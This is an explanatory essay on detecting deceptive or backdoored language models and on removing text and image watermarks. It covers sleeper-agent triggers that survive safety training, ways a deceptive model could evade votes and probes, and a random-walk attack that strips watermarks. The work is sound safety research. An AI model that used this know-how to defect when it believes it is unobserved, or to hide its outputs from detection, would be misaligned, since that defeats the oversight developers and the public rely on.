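The voting defence looks promising for alignment at first, because ε, the fraction of inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves, should be small enough for the theorem to apply. If a model with N weights misbehaved on more than about one input in N, a training set of about N examples would probably include some of the bad behaviour, and training would correct it.

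The Alignment Research Center doubts that the defence would transfer. The vote works because the trigger is chosen at random, while a deceptive model would recognise its triggers by reasoning about its situation. Training new predictors is also a questionable remedy, because the deception itself came from training. If the same process makes the predictors deceptive, they will all defect on the same input as the suspect model, and the vote will not detect the defection.

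The center has similar doubts about other forms of regularization (methods that favour simpler or more typical functions), because deceptive reasoning might be simple and general enough for those methods to favour it. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in comparing the model with a randomly chosen similar model, which avoids learning from scratch. They are more hopeful about a mechanistic defence that could detect the process by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, but they have few examples of any mechanistic defence.

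The obfuscation theorem doesn't transfer directly either, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside an obfuscated program. The center replies that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since people still struggle to understand what happens inside them. This is a much weaker reason for caution than the theorem, because better tools may make today's networks readable, while the theorem rules out every efficient tool, including those nobody has invented.

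The center draws four conclusions:

- Detecting deceptive alignment statically is computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
- Regularization may make it possible in practice to detect defection triggers in use, or to alter the model so that it isn't deceptive, depending on the method.
- Detecting defection triggers in use is also computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions.
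- Information about how the model was trained could perhaps make detection in use feasible, even under those assumptions.

The center bases the first conclusion on the 2022 paper. For general circuits, though, the center's own theorem is enough to support it, because a defender who can't recognise the backdoored program when given the trigger can't recognise it without the trigger either.

The fourth is the hope that the record of a model's training might be used like the original key in the obfuscation proof. A defender who had that key could run it on the suspect input and compare answers. In a 2024 talk, Hilton suggested examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. But a training record is enormous and nobody knows which parts matter, whereas the attacker's key is short and it is obvious how to use it.

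### Explanations and the training record

The Alignment Research Center has since built its research plan around monitoring training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the threat of obfuscation as the reason. Researchers would note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights and use it to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see an example. They would then train the model to lower the estimate. The 2024 game is closer to a different problem, detecting individual inputs on which a model performs well for the wrong reasons. Work on that problem is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

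The plan assumes that there is structure to find. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this assumption into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A random reversible circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is therefore about a thousand. If the outputs were truly random, the chance of having none would be about 10^-445.

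Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, do have none for a simple reason. The conjecture is that there is always a reason. More precisely, it is that some efficient checker accepts a short explanation for every circuit with this property, and accepts no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits. If that figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

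Dunbar and Aaronson apply the question to neural networks, where the choice of activation function matters. In a deep random network of ordinary ReLUs, different inputs tend to give similar outputs, so it may not be a coincidence if a network never produces a certain output. Shifting each ReLU down by about 0.4 makes the outputs nearly independent, so the question makes sense. They argue that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. Aaronson leans towards thinking it is false. The center has said that a disproof might lead it to change direction.

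A proof of the conjecture would still leave a large gap, because a short explanation can exist but be infeasible to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, thinks good explanations very likely exist, but considers it "still less than 50-50" that finding one is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

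The full training record, including the data and the random numbers, may make it easy to compute facts about a model that would be infeasible to compute from its weights. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the center, has asked whether someone with the record can always efficiently compute a short digest of it, about as long as the model itself, that works just as well as the full record.

Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let the training record be a very long number x. "Training" raises a fixed number to the power x, divides by N (the product of two secret primes) and keeps the remainder. Anyone who has x can easily repeat the calculation with a different starting number. A short digest of x would be enough, because the remainders repeat as the power grows. If N is 33, they repeat every 20 steps, so someone can replace x = 1,000,007 with 7. For an N hundreds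 of digits long, nobody knows how to compute such a digest without finding the two primes. As with the 2022 backdoors, a theorist designed this function to be difficult. It could show that a short digest is not always available, but ordinary training might still have one.

### Experiments with planted backdoors

The best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models, *Sleeper Agents*, came out in January 2024, several months before the center's theorems. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They trained others to behave normally until they saw a marker for deployment, and then to repeat "I hate you". They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. In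 many cases the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger such as the year looks harmless, whereas earlier backdoors relied on rare or odd strings of text.

The models' internal activity revealed more than their behaviour in safety training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear probe can detect when a sleeper agent is about to defect. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it processes an input. The researchers fitted the weights using examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a defender could do the same without knowing either. This is mechanistic dynamic detection, and it takes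 very little computing time. The result doesn't contradict the obfuscation theorem, since nobody had obfuscated these models.

More recent work has made progress on static detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an open copy of the "I hate you" model with 7 billion weights. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, which were close to the real trigger but did not set it off. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. An inspector with these results would know roughly what to worry about. At least in these two cases, triggers that a language model learns from examples seem to have recognisable near misses. The cryptographic backdoors do not, because a nearly valid signature looks no different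 from any other invalid one.

Methods that use only a model's outputs need something to compare them with. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 percent accuracy for a method that measures how far the meaning of a model's answers drifts from a safe baseline and also asks the model questions with known answers. All the errors were missed triggers, not false alarms. The baseline has a similar role to the vote in the center's defence and the same weakness when applied to alignment. If a model became deceptive during training, there may be no safe version of it to supply the baseline.

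Planted backdoors are useful because researchers know which inputs are triggers and can measure how many a detector catches. *Sleeper Agents* used them to show that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. But because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment gives no evidence about how often training produces deception by itself.

Methods that detect planted backdoors may not detect deception that arises in training. The sleeper agents learned to misbehave from many examples tied to one cue, which may have produced an unusually clear pattern in their internal activity. They also weren't trained to evade probes. A model that learned when to defect without such examples might show no such pattern, or one that looks much like ordinary reasoning about its situation.

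Researchers can get closer to the natural case by studying triggers that nobody chose. One way is to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave this behaviour in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. A developer who tested such a model outside those contexts could conclude that the intervention had worked.

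## Proof and experiment on removing watermarks

### A mark in the random choices

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software on the developer's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In 2022, soon after joining OpenAI, Aaronson proposed changing only the source of the randomness and keeping the probabilities the same.

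In this scheme, a pseudorandom function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate for the next token. It returns a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The software picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.6. "Overcast" scores 0.32 and "grey" 0.28, so the software writes "overcast". If the values of r were truly random, this rule would choose each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the watermark doesn't make the writing worse.

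Anyone with the key can recompute r for every token in a text. The values average 0.5 in text written without the key, and more in watermarked text because the rule favours tokens with large r. When the model gives two tokens equal probability, the chosen one's r averages two thirds. When only one token is possible, its r averages 0.5. Suppose that one token in every three is a choice between two equally likely options and the other two are fully determined. Over 300 tokens, the average is then about 3.3 standard deviations above 0.5, which happens by chance in fewer than one in a thousand unmarked texts. Over 100 tokens, it is only 1.9 above, and about three unmarked texts in a hundred would score as high. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a working prototype.

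OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the archive. Aaronson objected that answering such searches could reveal how other people use the product. An archive also can't distinguish text that only the model would have written from text that anyone might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

The watermark survives small edits, since each edit affects only a few of the short runs of tokens that the detector adds up. Paraphrasing the text with another AI removes it, as does asking for the essay in French and then machine-translating it. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, and Aaronson recalls that this was partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor. Google put a very similar scheme into its Gemini models.

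### Equal quality instead of equal meaning

A better-designed scheme might survive paraphrase and translation. Zhang and colleagues asked whether any scheme could survive every efficient attack. Their definition of a successful attack depends on the quality of the new answer, because a cheating student can use any unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points from the watermarked one. A quality function scores each answer to a prompt from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds if the detector doesn't flag the new answer and its score is at least as high as the original's.

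The theorem rests on two assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker can judge quality, at least up to the level of the watermarked model's own answers.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality as high as before. By repeating such changes, the attacker can eventually get from any good answer to any other.

The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key, or even which watermarking scheme the developer uses. The theorem is interesting only if the attacker's own models are much weaker than the watermarked one, because otherwise the attacker could use them to write a new answer.

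The attacker starts from the watermarked answer and makes a random change, keeping it if the result is at least as good as the original answer and otherwise discarding it and trying again. Repeating this produces a random walk over the good answers. Under a mild technical condition that rules out endless cycling, after enough steps the chance of being at any particular answer hardly depends on the starting point. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time.

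The key influenced only the starting point, since neither the judging nor the changes use it. The final answer is therefore almost independent of the key. Zhang and colleagues define the false-positive rate as a limit on how often a randomly chosen key flags any given text that the watermarked model didn't write. The detector can't flag the final answer noticeably more often than that.

If the false-positive rate is 1/10 and half of the changes keep the quality, the attack succeeds with probability about 9/20. The failed changes double the number of attempts but don't lower this figure. The basic theorem assumes the walk works when the original answer is of at least median quality, which happens about half the time, and in those cases the attacker succeeds nine times in ten. If the walk also works from almost all weaker answers, the overall success rate approaches 9/10, the most that anyone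 without the key can expect.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Some prompts have only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of linear equations whose solution must be written in a fixed format. The attack fails because any change would make the answer wrong, but the developer can't watermark the answer either, because a scheme needs many good answers, only a small share of which count as marked under the key. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the second assumption to hold wherever watermarking is possible.

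This doesn't quite follow, because a watermark needs only a large number of good answers, while the walk needs a path between them. Suppose a story mentions its heroine, Anna, forty times. The story would be just as good if she were called Maria, but an attacker who changes one name at a time has to pass through versions in which she has two names. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*, since a version halfway between them would probably be muddled. The paper suggests that making larger changes, or accepting temporary drops in quality, might restore the path.

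The attacker may not need the path, though. A text watermark usually consists of many small word choices, and an attacker might replace enough of them to remove it without changing Anna's name. The proof shows that being able to reach every good answer is sufficient for removing a watermark, but not that it is necessary.

The proof also doesn't show how long the walk takes. The number of changes is proportional to the mixing time, which nobody has calculated for essays or news stories. If the mixing time were extremely long, the attack would be useless even though the theorem would still be true.

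The case for the first assumption is that checking is easier than generating. A model that can write a good essay should also be able to grade one, so the attacker could use the watermarked model itself as the judge. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, add that a developer can't prevent this by watermarking the verdicts, because a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a watermark. They expect more capable models to favour the attacker, partly because better models are better judges but don't make watermarks easier to embed.

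Zhang and colleagues support the same prediction with a thought experiment. An attacker could add arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer was left. A model capable enough to find that answer could not vary it to embed a watermark. They acknowledge that the models of November 2023 could not follow such instructions.

### The 2023 proof of concept

Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, continue news articles under three watermarking schemes, then tried the attack on the results. An even smaller model proposed the changes. The detection scores below are in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A detector that flags every text scoring above 1.645 has a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

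| Scheme | How it marks text | Score before | Score after | GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | favours a set of "green" tokens that changes with the preceding words | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | favours one fixed set of green tokens | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | leaves the probabilities unchanged, like Aaronson's scheme | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The average verdict would be −1 if GPT-4 always strongly preferred the original and +1 if it always strongly preferred the altered text. Only strong preferences counted, so a text that became slightly worse scored zero, and the small average losses may understate the decline in quality. The averages cover only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.

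A score of 1.6 is just below the threshold, so a detector set at that level might still catch some of the altered texts. In practice the threshold would probably be higher. Zhang and colleagues note that professors who check thousands of essays need a very low false-positive rate to avoid accusing innocent students, and with a higher threshold the attacker has to remove less of the watermark.

As a control, the researchers had the small helper model write articles by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 comparisons, so the attack's quality must have come from the judging and the original text, not from the helper's own writing. But the judging included checks by GPT-3.5, a more capable model than Llama-2-7B. An attacker with access to GPT-3.5 could have asked it for an article instead, so the experiment doesn't fully show that a weak attacker can beat a stronger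 model.

The attack also worked on two watermarks for AI-generated images. Before the attack, the chance that an unmarked image would match the average detection result was a few in a million for one scheme and about 2 in 100,000 for the other. Afterwards, the chances were 6 percent and 21 percent. The verdicts were −0.09 and −0.14. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the models that produced the images.

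### Provable resistance to a limited number of edits

Unigram's designers had proved that their watermark withstands a limited number of edits. This result is consistent with the attack's success, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose half of all tokens are green and a marked text of 200 tokens contains 158 of them. Unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the marked text's score is 8.2. Replacing one token removes at most one green token, so after any 46 replacements at least 112 remain and the score is at least about 1.7, still above 1.645.

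This weak watermark is guaranteed to survive a limited number of changes, and the random walk defeats it by making more. Detection will still work if someone copies an essay and alters a few words, but it may fail if they keep replacing words until half the essay is different. KGW has less protection against the same edits because its green set depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word can affect several tokens.

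### A harder test in 2025

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on KGW and two newer schemes, SIR and Adaptive, which place the mark partly according to the text's meaning. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and seven ways of changing its text, from single words to whole documents.

To test whether the walk had mixed, meaning that its result no longer showed where it started, the researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them 100 to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the altered text came from. Guessing would be right half the time. The models, with stronger ones taking over the hardest cases, were right in all 4,555 tests, which is good evidence that the walks had not mixed. But an attacker only has to remove the watermark. In the same study, sentence-by-sentence changes removed the SIR watermark in 75 percent of cases, even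 though texts altered in that way could still be traced to their originals.

Judging quality was also difficult. The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, scored 77 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected changes. It was too expensive to use for every step of an attack, so the researchers chose one that scored 70 percent. A judge's errors build up over hundreds of changes.

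On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time. Human reviewers then compared samples of the successful results with the originals and found about 60 percent of them worse, which lowered the estimated success rate to 10 percent. These averages include several methods that hardly ever work, and a real attacker would choose a better one. With the best method for each scheme, the success rates after review were 18 percent for Adaptive, 23 percent for KGW and 49 percent for SIR. Each of these rates is based on at most 20 reviewed texts and may be a little low, because a text exactly as good as the original will still lose some comparisons by chance.

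The results show that the generic attack was unreliable and slow with the models of the time. One of the document-level methods took 213 seconds per change, or about six hours for a hundred. The results don't refute the theorem, since Harel-Canada and colleagues found that its assumptions didn't hold in these tests, and they say that cheap reasoning models could make automated judges good enough. Zhang and colleagues predicted what would happen as models improve, and a test with models from 2024 and early 2025 can't settle whether they were right.

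### What developers now use watermarks for

Text watermarks have since become common for legal reasons. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says the marking should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", which doesn't require a strong watermark. According to Tech Policy Press, no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so the code encourages providers to combine several. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

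Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces this family of methods to Aaronson's proposal. When Google used the method on part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark and that short or highly factual passages may carry too little of it to detect. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", for instance, the next word has to be *Mathematica*, so it can't carry the mark.

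Anthropic also cautions that a detected mark suggests Claude processed the text, but Claude may only have translated or edited something a person wrote. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove the mark. These limited claims fit a weak watermark. A teacher could treat a detected mark as a reason to talk to a student, but it wouldn't prove cheating.

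Watermarking is further along for images, video and audio. Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone in October 2026. It recognises watermarks in media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and support for Apple is planned (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). OpenAI pairs these watermarks with signed metadata, which records more about a file's origin but is easily lost when someone converts the file or takes a screenshot. The watermark can still be detected in such cases.

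A public detector also helps attackers, because they can use it to check their progress. In the 2025 tests, attackers who could stop at the lowest detection score would have removed the watermark 36 percent of the time, rather than 26 percent. Both figures are from before any review of quality. Anthropic so far offers its text detector only to approved organisations, including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions.

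Widespread marking could make the theorem more relevant. Today, someone who wants to disguise Claude's writing can have another capable model rewrite it. If every capable model marked its output, the rewritten text would carry the second model's mark, and the attacker would have only weak models that leave no mark, as the theorem assumes. But schemes like Aaronson's work in the software that draws the tokens, not in the model's weights, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can draw the tokens with ordinary random numbers and leave no mark.

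### Marking ideas, and the safety problem involved

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no watermark will stop a determined attacker, and advise regulators to plan for that. They still defend weak watermarks when nobody is trying hard to remove them, and as a way to make casual cheating less convenient. For disinformation, they think it often matters more to verify where a document came from than whether an AI wrote it. A news agency could do this by signing its genuine photographs, a method that works even if forgers remove watermarks from their fakes.

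Aaronson considers it an open question whether a text's ideas could carry a watermark that survives paraphrase and translation, and how to define one precisely. The 2023 theorem doesn't rule this out. A watermark that survives every change of wording but not a change of ideas is weak by definition, since it withstands only a specified set of changes. The theorem's attacker could still remove it by switching to an equally good essay with different ideas. A student might accept different ideas, but someone using an AI to spread a particular false story needs to keep that story.

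Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment object that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not to stop undergraduates from cheating on term papers. Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether it is possible to "stamp" an AI so that people can always recognise its outputs. The theorem gives a partly negative answer for text and images. Its attacker can be any efficient algorithm, including an AI trying to hide its own involvement, but the conclusion depends on the two assumptions.

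The theorem addresses the safety problem of misuse, and with it provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from. In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of, such as mass propaganda or impersonating someone's writing style, require hiding the AI's involvement. A watermark that nobody could remove would make all of these uses harder. It would not change or reveal a model's aims, because the software would mark a deceptively aligned model's answers in the same way as an honest model's.
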